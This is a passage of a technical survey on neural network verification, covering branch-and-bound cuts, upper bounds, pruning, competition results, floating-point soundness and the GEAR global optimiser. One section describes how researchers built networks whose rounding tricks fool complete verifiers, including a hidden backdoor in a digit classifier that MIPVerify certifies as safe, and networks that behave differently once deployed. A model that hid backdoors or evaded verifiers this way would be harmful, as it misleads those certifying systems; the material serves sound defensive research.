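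- It tries to prove the same piece again with fewer neurons fixed. If switching off neuron 3 is enough, the cut becomes d₃ = 1, which helps in branches that have not yet split neuron 3. A cut that involves ten neurons excludes one on-off pattern in 1,024, while a cut that involves three excludes one in eight.
- Before the main search, it grows several shallow trees that split different neurons. A cut found in one tree is valid in all of them.

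Like iSAT, SMT solvers also record why a series of choices failed. But Zhou and colleagues point out that these solvers cannot efficiently use such a record to tighten bounds where the search has not split any of the neurons involved.

On the small oval22 networks, inferred cuts alone raised the number of proofs from 20 to 22 out of 30, while the generic solver's cuts raised it to 25. BICCOS reached 26 by using both. On the large networks, it had to rely on inferred cuts alone. These added only three to six proofs per benchmark, and BICCOS still missed 43 possible proofs on cifar100 2024.

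### E-Globe and the upper side of the gap

When a lower bound on the margin is negative, the property may be false or the bound may just be loose. A good upper bound on the minimum helps to tell these cases apart. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, compute one from an exact description of the network that has no binary variables. For each unstable neuron they write

z = p − q, a = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and pq = 0.

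If z = 3, then p = 3 and q = 0. If z = −2, then p = 0 and q = 2. The condition pq = 0 is nonlinear, but a local optimiser can handle it without trying on-off combinations one by one. The optimiser may stop at a local minimum, but this still gives a valid upper bound because any point that satisfies the constraints is a real input with its real output. In practice, E-Globe lets pq be as large as 10⁻⁵, which changes the bound by less than 10⁻⁵.

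E-Globe alternates this calculation with lower bounds from β-CROWN and splits neurons until the two bounds are close enough. It prioritises splits that agree with the on-off pattern at the best point found. After a split it restarts the optimiser from the previous solution, which made each solve two to five times as fast in one test.

Li and colleagues first tested E-Globe's upper bound alone, on networks with two hidden layers of 50 or 256 neurons. For ten images of digits with pixel changes of up to 0.1, computing the bound took 1.4 seconds on average, while a mixed-integer solver took 161 seconds to find the exact minimum. On 100 colour photographs, the solver's time grew almost exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. With more than about 120 unstable neurons, the solver was typically a hundred times slower than E-Globe, and many runs reached the limit of 2,500 seconds. But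 unlike E-Globe's upper bound, the solver proves that its answer is the minimum.

The comparison with gradient attacks has a similar problem. With pixel changes of up to 0.03, E-Globe's bounds averaged 0.003 above the true minimum and the attack's averaged 0.204 above it. But the attack took 0.002 seconds per image, so it could have restarted thousands of times in the ten seconds that a harder E-Globe solve can take. Li and colleagues also recorded no bound for the attack whenever it found no counterexample, although the output at any point it tried is a valid upper bound.

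The evidence for the complete method is thinner. Li and colleagues report that it was two to three orders of magnitude faster than a mixed-integer solver, depending on the gap allowed between the bounds, but they show this for only one hard image. They class the method as formally incomplete. The printed algorithm also updates the overall lower bound with the largest bound among the new branches, but only the smallest bound over all remaining branches is valid. This may be a misprint, since the description refers to all remaining branches.

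### Pruning a network before optimising it

An engineer who trains a network to replace a slow simulation can choose one that is easy to optimise over. Pruning removes the least important parts of a trained network. In *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the mixed-integer program easier to solve.

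They trained 780 networks to imitate a function of two variables with several local minima. The networks had about 10,000 to 200,000 parameters and ranged from two wide layers to twenty narrow ones. Another 260 networks imitated part of a chemical plant. Gurobi and the open-source solver HiGHS then searched for the optimum of each network, with a limit of two hours. The study compared three ways of pruning:

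- Weight pruning removes the individual weights closest to zero.
- Node pruning removes the neurons whose incoming weights are smallest.
- Structured perspective regularisation adds a penalty during training that pushes all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero, and then removes those neurons.

In each case, the researchers retrained the network after pruning to recover some of the lost accuracy.

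Pruning helps the solver by making the LPs smaller, reducing the number of binary variables, and bringing the limits l and u closer together. Lastrucci and colleagues prove that removing a weight can never widen the limits from interval arithmetic. The width of a neuron's input range is the sum of the widths of the incoming ranges, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Setting a weight to zero removes one term from this sum, and a ReLU never makes a range wider. The narrower ranges then feed into the next layer, so deep networks gain the most. Retraining could widen the limits again, but in the experiments they still narrowed steadily as pruning increased.

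On the smallest networks, pruning made Gurobi ten to a thousand times as fast. Without pruning, Gurobi timed out on many of the larger ones. For networks with 200,000 parameters, it began to finish within two hours when structured regularisation had removed 60 per cent of the neurons. Plain node pruning had to remove 80 per cent of the neurons, and weight pruning had to remove 99 per cent of the weights. Weight pruning is less effective at a given percentage because a neuron keeps its binary variable until it has lost all its incoming or outgoing weights. Removing 80 per cent of the weights eliminated only 13 to 32 per cent of the binary variables.

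Pruning can reduce accuracy. Before pruning, the average error was 0.9 to 1.9 per cent for the smallest networks and 0.3 to 0.4 per cent for the largest. Light pruning of the weights slightly improved the smallest networks, but removing 99 per cent of the weights from a small, deep one raised its error by as much as 70 percentage points. The large networks lost less accuracy, so a heavily pruned large network could be about as accurate as a small unpruned one and faster to optimise. For a single optimisation, the extra training may take more time than pruning saves.

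The solver's bounds hold for the pruned and retrained network but are not guaranteed to hold for the original. This is no drawback if the engineer uses the pruned network, but the method cannot prove a property of an existing network that will stay in service.

### Mixed-integer solvers in the verification competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* shows how much verifiers still depend on generic solvers. The seven tools ran on rented machines of equal cost. Each correct answer within the time limit earned 10 points and each wrong one lost 150, so one wrong answer caused by a solver's rounding would cancel fifteen correct ones.

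| Place | Tool | Outside solver listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Gurobi, on certain benchmarks |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | Gurobi, for LPs |
| 3 | PyRAT | none |
| 4 | CORA | none |
| 5 | NNV | none |
| 6 | nnenum | GLPK for LPs, or Gurobi |
| 7 | SobolBox | none |

Only α,β-CROWN's description mentions solving a mixed-integer program, which the tool does for smaller networks after computing tight bounds for every neuron with α-CROWN. NeuralSAT combines an SMT solver's clause learning with bounds designed for neural networks, and uses Gurobi only for linear programs. PyRAT came third on a machine without a graphics processor.

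α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. Neither placing shows how much the mixed-integer solver contributed, because the scores combine everything a tool does. The oval22 results of Zhou and colleagues are more informative. There, a generic solver's cuts added five proofs to the 20 that β-CROWN found without them, whereas on the networks with millions of parameters they added none.

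## Rounding errors in IBEX, Gurobi and the JET solver

Gurobi and most network verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of almost every operation. A bound that would be correct in exact arithmetic can therefore come out slightly too high or too low, and if the error moves it across a threshold, the result is a false proof. Interval solvers such as IBEX and JET prevent this with directed rounding.

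### How rounding spoils a bound

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones, but rounding errors are easier to see with three decimal digits. Suppose a neuron computes 1000 + 1 − 1000 from left to right. The first sum, 1001, rounds to 1000, so the result is 0 instead of 1. A solver that relied on this result could produce a false proof that the neuron's value never exceeds 0.5.

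The same error occurs in 64-bit arithmetic with larger numbers. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰, which comes out as 0, although 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives the correct answer. Everyday numbers also produce errors, but tiny ones. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) gives the example of (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), whose results differ by about 10⁻¹⁶.

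Directed rounding rounds the lower end of an interval down and the upper end up. With three significant digits, it turns 1000 + 1 into [1000, 1010], and subtracting 1000 leaves [0, 10], which is wide but contains the true value of 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, the example with 10²⁰ gives [0, 16384], which contains 2020. A network's stored weights are exact binary numbers, but a pixel change of 8/255 is not, so the solver also has to enclose it in a tiny interval.

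Rounding error depends heavily on the number format. When 784 numbers between −1 and 1 are added one after another, the error is at most about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ in 64-bit arithmetic but can reach almost 0.04 in 32-bit arithmetic. The total is typically far smaller because the individual rounding errors partly cancel. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can run in either format. If its lower bound on a margin is 3, rounding is unlikely to matter, but a bound of 10⁻⁶ computed in 32-bit arithmetic is much less certain.

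### Turning an LP's answer into a rigorous bound

An LP solver rounds at many steps and returns only an approximate optimum. *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (Neumaier and Shcherbina, 2004) showed that quick calculations before and after solving the LP are enough to obtain a safe bound, without repeating all of the solver's work in interval arithmetic, which would be slow.

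Suppose the LP minimises c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, with each variable xᵢ between limits lᵢ and uᵢ. Besides x, the solver returns a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how strongly that constraint holds up the minimum. Let y be any list of multipliers that are not negative. Since Ax − b cannot be negative either,

c·x ≥ c·x − y·(Ax − b) = y·b + r·x, where r = c − Aᵀy.

Each term rᵢxᵢ is smallest at one of the variable's two limits, so a lower bound on the LP's minimum is

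y·b + the sum over i of min(rᵢlᵢ, rᵢuᵢ).

This holds however inaccurate the multipliers are. Only this short formula needs directed rounding, and the solver can find y in ordinary arithmetic.

For example, the minimum of x subject to 3x ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 is 1/3. A solver that works to three digits might return the multiplier 0.334 and report a minimum of 0.334, which is too high. The correction uses r = 1 − 3 × 0.334 = −0.002. The smallest value of rx is −0.002, at x = 1, so the rigorous lower bound is 0.334 − 0.002 = 0.332.

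If x could be as large as 1,000, the correction would be −2 and the bound would be useless. Neumaier and Shcherbina therefore require rigorous limits "of reasonable size" on every variable. When a network's inputs are confined to a box, interval arithmetic gives rigorous limits for every neuron, but these can become large in deep networks.

Linear bound propagation has a similar advantage, because a poorly optimised slope loosens the bound without making it wrong. The remaining risk is rounding error when the verifier computes and substitutes the lines.

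A verifier often must prove that an LP has no solution, for instance when it has added the violated property as a constraint. The same formula works with c = 0. If a solution existed, the formula would give a lower bound on 0, so a positive result proves that there is none. *Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts* (Cook et al., 2009) credits Neumaier and Shcherbina with such certificates and with the idea of safe cuts, which stay valid despite rounding.

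A mixed-integer solver has to apply these corrections on every branch, so a verifier that receives only the final answer from a commercial solver cannot add them afterwards. Neumaier and Shcherbina give an example on which many leading mixed-integer solvers failed, and note that wrong answers can occur even when all the coefficients and solution values are small whole numbers.

### IBEX and Gurobi on six equations

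IBEX is an interval solver that combines directed rounding with interval constraint propagation and splitting. It returns small boxes that should each contain a true solution. Tsao and Talbot compared it with Gurobi 12.0.3 on a system of six equations in six angles, taken from IBEX's own examples. IBEX returned 16 boxes. Gurobi returned one point, and three of its six coordinates lay just outside the nearest box.

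| Angle | Gurobi | IBEX | Distance outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₂ | 2.528671886043263 | 2.528671886043245 to 2.528671886043252 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| t₃ | 2.200031289188270 | 2.200031289188303 to 2.200031289188314 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| t₄ | 2.463425269084723 | 2.463425269084697 to 2.463425269084708 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Both solvers used their default settings. Gurobi's default tolerance allows an error of up to 10⁻⁶ in each constraint, which is 30 million times the largest distance in the table. The tolerance applies to the equations, while the distances are between angles, but the error in an equation can be compared with it directly. One of the equations is 3 sin t₂ + 2 sin t₃ + sin t₄ = 3.9701, whose constant has only four decimal places. If the box contains a true solution, Gurobi's point misses this equation by less than 2 × 10⁻¹³, which is also far below the tolerance.

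Tsao and Talbot conclude that Gurobi "cannot guarantee that its solutions are numerically sound". They are right, but Gurobi's answer was far more accurate than its tolerance requires. The example is also weak evidence about verification. A false proof would require the solver to miss every solution, and here Gurobi closely approximated one. The equations also contain sines and cosines, which Tsao and Talbot think contributed to the error, while the mixed-integer program for a ReLU network contains neither.

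A tolerance by itself loosens the constraints, so it can create false counterexamples but not false proofs. A verifier can catch most false counterexamples by running the network on them. False proofs come from steps that discard possibilities, such as tightening a neuron's limits or comparing a branch's bound with the threshold.

### Networks built to fool a verifier

Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that rounding can cause false proofs about networks. Their main target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates a ReLU network into a mixed-integer program. Their simplest network has one input x between 0 and 1, and its key neuron is

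C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1),

where ω is a huge number. The value B comes from earlier neurons. It is 1 for x up to 0.5 and falls steadily above that.

For x up to 0.5, C is 1 and the network chooses the first of two classes. Just above 0.5, ωB − ω is a large negative number, so C is 0 and the network chooses the second class. But a solver that adds ω and 1 first loses the 1, as in the three-digit example. C then appears to be 0 on the whole interval, as if the network always chose the second class.

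Zombori and colleagues asked MIPVerify whether any input changed the label assigned at x = 0.75. They tried 500 slopes for B and 17 values of ω, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. MIPVerify gave a false proof for each of the 8,500 combinations, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK.

Anyone inspecting the network would notice such large weights, so they also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers, which reduces a typical weight to about 6.5 or 2.1 respectively. For ω = 2⁵⁴, MIPVerify gave wrong results on at least 92 per cent of these networks with all three solvers, and on every network for larger values of ω.

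They then used the trick to hide a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. When the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network changed its answer to the next digit. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.1 could trigger the backdoor on every image, so the true robust error was 100 per cent. MIPVerify with Gurobi reported 4.38 per cent, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

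In preliminary tests of other verifiers, Neurify, which uses linear relaxations, declared all 1,000 images safe. nnenum declared 180 of 980 safe, and a combination of DeepPoly with a mixed-integer solver declared 33 of 980 safe. ReluVal, which uses symbolic intervals, gave no false proof on the simplest network but could not process the classifier. Zombori and colleagues also found weaknesses in ReluVal's rounding and thought that a network designed to fool it could probably do so.

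The proposed defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This barely affects an ordinary network, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11 per cent and its robust error at 4.38 per cent. But the two large terms in the backdoor no longer cancel. With ω = 2⁵⁴ they can differ by millions, so the 1 no longer determines the sign. The backdoor stops working in about half of the cases, and in the rest it still works but the verifier can detect it. In one such case, MIPVerify detected the backdoor on 98.3 per cent of the test images.

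Training does not normally produce huge terms that cancel so exactly. The attack therefore matters most when the supplier of a network has a reason to deceive the person certifying it. The defence works only against this attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

### How JET works

JET is a generic constraint solver that uses directed rounding on both CPUs and GPUs. Tsao and Talbot presented it at a workshop in July 2026. They built it on Turbo, a GPU solver for problems with discrete variables, and describe it as the first sound GPU solver for continuous constraints.

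Like iSAT, JET receives the network as equations, along with the input box and the violated property. It writes each ReLU as a = max(0, z), without a binary variable. A sigmoid or tanh could replace the maximum, although the published tests use only ReLUs.

JET breaks these equations into constraints with at most three variables, which suit the processor's architecture. It narrows intervals forwards and backwards, as iSAT does, and rounds outwards each time, so it cannot lose a solution.

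After narrowing a box, JET runs the network at the midpoint and stops with a counterexample if the output violates the property. Otherwise it halves the widest input interval, or sets the box aside as undecided if no side is wider than 10⁻⁶. If JET processes every box without setting any aside, the property holds. JET splits only inputs because they determine every other value in the network.

Directed rounding solves the rounding problem but not the dependency problem. JET has the same difficulty with wide sums as iSAT, and breaking them into small constraints adds many auxiliary variables. A weighted sum of 100 inputs needs about 200 such constraints. Tsao and Talbot name this growth and the looseness of plain intervals as JET's two main bottlenecks. They plan to add a method that tracks relations between neurons.

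### Nine instances of SAT-ReLU

Tsao and Talbot tested JET on SAT-ReLU, a benchmark from the annual verification competition whose correct answers are known in advance. According to Ladner and colleagues, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables each, and turned each formula into a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. A counterexample to the network's property exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

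Each formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and a solution must satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. The neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other choice of zeros and ones. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of such neurons, one per clause, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

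The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output to exclude these values. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. If y₂ is the sum of this expression over all variables, a solution is an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. This construction uses one neuron per clause and two per variable, as the benchmark's networks do.

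Here y₁ can never exceed 1 and y₂ can never be negative, so every counterexample satisfies both of these conditions with exact equality, at a single corner of the box. A rounding error of any size in the wrong direction can therefore make the solver miss it. With directed rounding, the computed range always includes the exact value, so the solver does not rule out the counterexample.

Tsao and Talbot chose nine of the 100 instances, three from each of three sizes, and gave each verifier five minutes per instance. They switched off the attacks that several verifiers run before attempting a proof. NeuralSAT and JET gave the same answers on a CPU as on a GPU.

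| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT, CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |

All the wrong answers were false proofs about two of the smallest networks. IBEX is missing from the table because it crashed with a memory error. NeuralSAT's undecided instance ended in an error from its connection to a mixed-integer solver.

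JET found the counterexamples in both networks that had led to false proofs elsewhere. But it gave no other answers and proved no property true, so the test is only weak evidence that JET is sound. Its use of directed rounding at every step is a stronger argument for soundness.

Tsao and Talbot call JET's performance "competitive". JET decided more instances correctly than PyRAT or α,β-CROWN under these conditions, but NeuralSAT decided four times as many as JET, and Marabou three times as many. JET timed out on every medium and large instance. This may be partly because splitting the inputs can mean trying up to 2ᵛ combinations of true and false for v variables.

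The α,β-CROWN results also need to be interpreted with caution, because the new test does not measure how reliable the tool is as its developers entered it in the 2025 competition. Tsao and Talbot acknowledge that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both solved the whole SAT-ReLU benchmark in that competition without a wrong answer. Both tools used settings that combined attacks with a mixed-integer solver, whereas the new test switched off the attacks and used α,β-CROWN's default branch and bound.

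It is also unclear whether rounding caused the false proofs. A verifier that treats y₁ ≤ 1 as proof that y₁ never reaches 1 would make the same mistake in exact arithmetic. However, α,β-CROWN gave different answers on the two processors for one instance, which suggests small numerical differences played some part. Repeating the runs at higher precision would help settle the question.

PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for the CPU version, so the GPU version's two errors do not contradict their claim. The GPU version relies on PyTorch, a software library that offers no control over rounding. The CPU version gave no wrong answers but finished only one instance. Tsao and Talbot attribute its slowness to repeatedly switching the processor's rounding direction.

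### Bugs and borderline counterexamples

Switching off the attacks would matter less if attacks found every counterexample. SoundnessBench, by Zhou and colleagues, tests verifiers on hidden counterexamples that attacks fail to find. Its results suggest that ordinary programming errors are at least as serious as rounding. Faulty pooling code, not rounding, caused the false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The networks were trained to make a wrong label win by about 0.01 at each planted counterexample, which is far more than a typical rounding error in a small network.

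Marabou's false proofs may be more relevant to rounding, since its developers suspected that the connection to Gurobi caused them. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier case from the 2023 competition, in which Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. The organisers later found these results unsound because of problems with an outside solver. Comparing the tools' answers could not expose the fault because no other tool had found a counterexample.

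PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs on SoundnessBench. PyRAT's conservative approach may have limited what it could prove. On networks with one convolutional layer and no planted counterexample, it proved 25 per cent of the instances, while α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting proved 45 per cent.

Ladner and colleagues list the incorrect results in the main track of the 2026 competition, which had 3,373 instances. PyRAT had none, α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and a new tool called Agate had 955. Agate's developer traced invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that prepared them, and has since fixed it. The counts include missing counterexamples, so they do not show how many false proofs the tools gave.

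Competitions before 2026 accepted counterexamples that missed the conditions by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore correctly prove a property while another earned points for a "counterexample" that satisfied only the loosened conditions. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly inside the allowed set. If the output misses its condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. The output tolerance matters for benchmarks such as SAT-ReLU, where rounding alone can make a correct counterexample miss its condition.

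### A proof about the wrong arithmetic

Even a rigorous solver usually proves a statement about the network as evaluated in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results. In the three-digit example, a solver might evaluate the neuron as (1000 − 1000) + 1 and correctly prove that its exact value is 1, while a device that computes (1000 + 1) − 1000 will output 0. Directed rounding in the solver does not help, because its calculation needed no rounding.

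Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity examined this problem in *No soundness in the real world* (2025), which Tsao and Talbot cite. They built networks that respond to features of the environment they run in, such as the order and precision of additions. Such a network can behave well in the verifier's model but badly once deployed. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks.

Zombori and colleagues had already argued that a proof should cover the calculation the network actually performs. This is difficult on parallel hardware, which may group the terms of a sum differently from one run to the next. The number of possible groupings grows exponentially with the number of terms, so a verifier cannot check them one by one.

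It can instead widen each neuron's range by the largest error that any order of addition could cause. For a sum of 784 terms between −1 and 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, this adds almost 0.04 to each side, and later layers can magnify it. The competition avoids the problem for counterexamples by running them all through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. Ladner and colleagues note that this makes the results reproducible but cannot settle borderline cases for other implementations.

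## GEAR, a global solver built from a network verifier

Most researchers in this field have applied general-purpose solvers to networks. The developers of α,β-CROWN instead extended a network verifier to minimise ordinary formulas subject to constraints. In November 2026 they presented GEAR, a global optimiser that solved more of 505 test problems than any of six established solvers. GEAR also relies on linear programs and special-purpose proofs that do not come from network verification, so its results cannot be credited to network verification alone.

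### Splitting curved neurons

The obvious place to split a ReLU's input range is 0, where its two straight pieces meet, but curved functions have no such point. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB, which can split the input range of any nonlinear operation in a network, including products of two variables.

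GenBaB looks for the cut that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two pieces. It finds these cuts in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores them in a table. Building the table took between 49 seconds and 13 minutes per network.

GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split. Recomputing the output bound for every candidate would take too long, so it recalculates only the lines for the operations that directly follow the candidate. It then skips the remaining steps back to the network's inputs by using the linear bounds it stored for each neuron during its first pass.

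Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on four-layer classifiers of small colour photographs, with pixel changes of up to 1/255. For each network they took 100 images that plain linear bound propagation could not prove safe and for which a gradient attack found no counterexample. The table shows how many of these α,β-CROWN proved safe within 300 seconds, first with tuned slopes alone and then with GenBaB.

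| Activation | 100 neurons per layer, slopes only | With GenBaB | 500 neurons per layer, slopes only | With GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 58 | 16 | 24 |
| tanh | 25 | 49 | not tested | not tested |
| Sine | 4 | 60 | 4 | 22 |
| GELU | 44 | 82 | 27 | 39 |

Most of the gain on the small sine network came from the new rule for choosing which neuron to split. The verifier completed 9 proofs with an older rule that always cut in the middle, 56 with the new rule, and 60 when it also used the stored cuts. Splitting did not help on a nine-layer sigmoid classifier of handwritten digits, where the verifier proved 62 images safe with or without it.

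GenBaB also works on formulas that are only partly a network. In one benchmark from the verification competition, a network takes electricity demand as input and outputs a plan for how much each power plant should produce. The verifier must prove that the plan respects physical limits, such as the balance between supply and demand. These limits involve sines, products and squares, so the verifier bounds the network and the physics as a single formula. An attack refuted one of the 23 properties, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN proved 16. Splitting only the ReLUs gave 18 proofs with an older rule for choosing neurons and 21 with the new one, so splitting the curved operations as well added one proof.

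### α,β-CROWN as a general solver

By May 2026, α,β-CROWN met the definition of a generic solver. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, it accepts operations such as division, powers, logarithms and trigonometric functions, as well as network layers. The user writes a formula as a PyTorch program and can ask for a proof of a property, upper and lower bounds, or a minimum or maximum.

To minimise a function, α,β-CROWN runs the usual branch-and-bound loop. Linear bound propagation gives the lower bounds, and a gradient search in each box finds values the function actually takes. In one of the tutorial's examples, the solver finds a control action between −5 and 5 that minimises a weighted sum of the two variables describing the system's next state, while keeping one of them below 2. The objective has to be linear in the formula's outputs, but the user can add a nonlinear objective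 as an extra output.

The program also imitates dReal's interface, so someone with a dReal script in Python can change the line that loads the solver and keep the same variables, constraints and δ. This makes it easy to try the verifier on problems where dReal is slow, as it was on many neural Lyapunov functions.

### Why the bound has to include the constraints

GEAR minimises a function f₀(x) over a box, subject to constraints f₁(x) ≤ 0, …, fₘ(x) ≤ 0. In *GEAR*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the problem of minimising x on [0, 1] subject to x ≥ 1/2 to show why a verifier's usual bound is not enough.

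The smallest allowed value of x is 1/2. A lower bound on x that ignores the constraint is 0 on every box that contains 0. Since 0 is less than 1/2, the solver can never discard the box that contains 0, however often it splits. A gradient search that ignores the constraint also fails, because it ends at x = 0, which is not allowed.

GEAR adds a multiple of the constraint to the objective. In the form 1/2 − x ≤ 0, the left side is never positive at an allowed point. For any weight λ ≥ 0, the sum

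x + λ(1/2 − x)

is therefore at most x at every allowed point, and its minimum over the whole box is a valid lower bound on the answer.

| Weight λ | Sum | Minimum on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 + x/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3/2 | 3/4 − x/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 − x | 0 |

With λ = 1, the bound is exact without any splitting. Like a poorly chosen slope for a ReLU, a poorly chosen weight loosens the bound but never makes it wrong.

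### How GEAR processes a box

GEAR treats the objective and all the constraints as outputs of one formula. On each box, linear bound propagation computes one linear lower bound for each output. Linear constraints stay exact. GEAR repeats the following steps, each time processing the boxes with the lowest lower bounds together on a graphics processor.

1. Shrink the box by applying the backward step of interval constraint propagation to every linear constraint, including the linear bounds inherited from the parent box. In the small problem, this cuts [0, 1] to [1/2, 1] at once.
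2. Compute new linear bounds on the smaller box. The constraints also tighten the ranges of intermediate results. If x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1] and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, neither variable's range can shrink, but a later operation on x₁ + x₂ now has an input of at most 1 instead of 2.
3. Test whether the box contains any allowed point. If the linear bound on one constraint is positive everywhere in the box, GEAR discards the box. It also looks for a weighted sum of several constraints that is positive everywhere, which can expose a contradiction between constraints that each have solutions.
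4. Find weights that give a high lower bound on the objective, and discard the box if the bound reaches the best value found so far.
5. Search some of the remaining boxes for better allowed points.
6. Split each box that is left.

In step 4, the best possible weights give the same bound as an LP built from the linear bounds. GEAR approaches these weights with 20 steps of gradient ascent and 500 steps of an LP method suited to GPUs. It also solves the LP on the CPU for the 16 boxes with the lowest bounds. Unlike α-CROWN, GEAR does not tune the slopes of the lines inside the formula. Changing a slope would require a new pass through the formula, whereas changing a weight only requires adding up linear functions that GEAR has already computed.

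The search in step 5 minimises the objective plus a penalty for each violated constraint:

f₀(x) + (ρ/2) Σ max(0, fᵢ(x) + μᵢ/ρ)².

After each round of gradient steps, GEAR replaces μᵢ with max(0, μᵢ + ρfᵢ(x)), so a constraint that is still violated gets more weight in the next round. In the small problem with ρ = 1 and μ starting at 0, the first two rounds end at x = 0 and raise μ to 1/2 and then to 1. The third ends at x = 1/2, the correct answer. GEAR can skip the first two rounds because it sets the initial μ from the weights of the lower bound. Here λ = 1 gives μ = 1, so the first round ends at x = 1/2. GEAR accepts a point only if it satisfies the original constraints to within 10⁻⁶.

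In step 6, GEAR chooses which variable to split by extending a rule from α,β-CROWN, which scores each variable by its width and its coefficient in the objective's linear bound. That rule would never split a variable that appears only in the constraints, so GEAR also adds the variable's coefficients in the constraints, each multiplied by its constraint's weight. It normally splits the variable with the highest total.

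### The test on 505 problems

Zhou and colleagues compared GEAR with six other global solvers on 505 problems from two public collections. All the variables in these problems are continuous and have finite ranges. The problems are general optimisation tasks, such as designing water networks and packing circles, so the results do not measure how well GEAR bounds neural networks.

Each solver had 180 seconds per problem on a computer with an eight-core processor and an Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU, which only GEAR used. A problem counted as solved if the solver returned a feasible point and a lower bound within about 0.01 per cent of the objective value at that point.

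| Solver | Allowed point found | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GEAR | 501 | 421 |
| Gurobi | 472 | 401 |
| SCIP | 481 | 364 |
| BARON | 403 | 297 |
| Xpress | 391 | 296 |
| Couenne | 374 | 282 |
| LindoGlobal | 349 | 274 |

The six other solvers together solved 427 problems. GEAR solved 16 that none of them could, and missed 22 that at least one of them solved. GEAR solved more problems than Gurobi in one collection (251 to 227) but fewer in the other (170 to 174).

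Zhou and colleagues ran Gurobi, SCIP and Xpress on one problem at a time, using all 16 processor threads. They ran BARON, Couenne and LindoGlobal on 16 problems at once, with one thread per problem, so these solvers' results might improve if each problem ran alone. The researchers chose one configuration for each competing solver, mostly by testing on 40 of the problems.

GEAR needs a few seconds to translate a problem and start the graphics processor. On the 405 problems that both GEAR and at least one other solver completed, the fastest other solver typically took less than a tenth of a second, while GEAR took 4 to 29 seconds depending on the problem's size. GEAR was faster on only eight of them. If the time limit had been below about 35 seconds instead of 180, Gurobi would have solved more problems than GEAR.

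### Where each side wins

GEAR's lead over Gurobi comes entirely from problems with exponentials, logarithms, roots or trigonometric functions. GEAR solved 131 of these 147 problems and Gurobi solved 110. On the other 358, which contain only polynomials and fractions, GEAR solved 290 and Gurobi 291. All 16 problems that only GEAR solved are in the first group. Relaxing the functions in that group one operation at a time, as BARON does with the sigmoid, gives loose bounds.

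The number of variables also matters.

| Variables | Problems | GEAR | Gurobi | Any of the six other solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5 | 183 | 182 | 177 | 182 |
| 6 to 20 | 151 | 145 | 127 | 140 |
| 21 to 100 | 80 | 66 | 66 | 71 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 65 | 28 | 29 | 32 |
| over 1,000 | 26 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

GEAR solved none of the 26 problems with more than 1,000 variables, but the other six solvers together solved only two. A classifier of 784-pixel images would fall in the range of variable counts where GEAR solved fewer than half of the problems.

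Zhou and colleagues read the logs of the 22 problems that GEAR solved but neither Gurobi nor SCIP did. On five of them, GEAR replaced each variable x by e^y. For example, √x + 1/x on [1/4, 36] bends downwards for x above 4, so a tangent there is not a lower bound. In terms of y, the function becomes e^(y/2) + e^(−y), which bends upwards everywhere. Every tangent is then a lower bound on the whole range, and a few are enough to find the minimum of 1.89. This substitution is an old optimisation technique and runs on the CPU.

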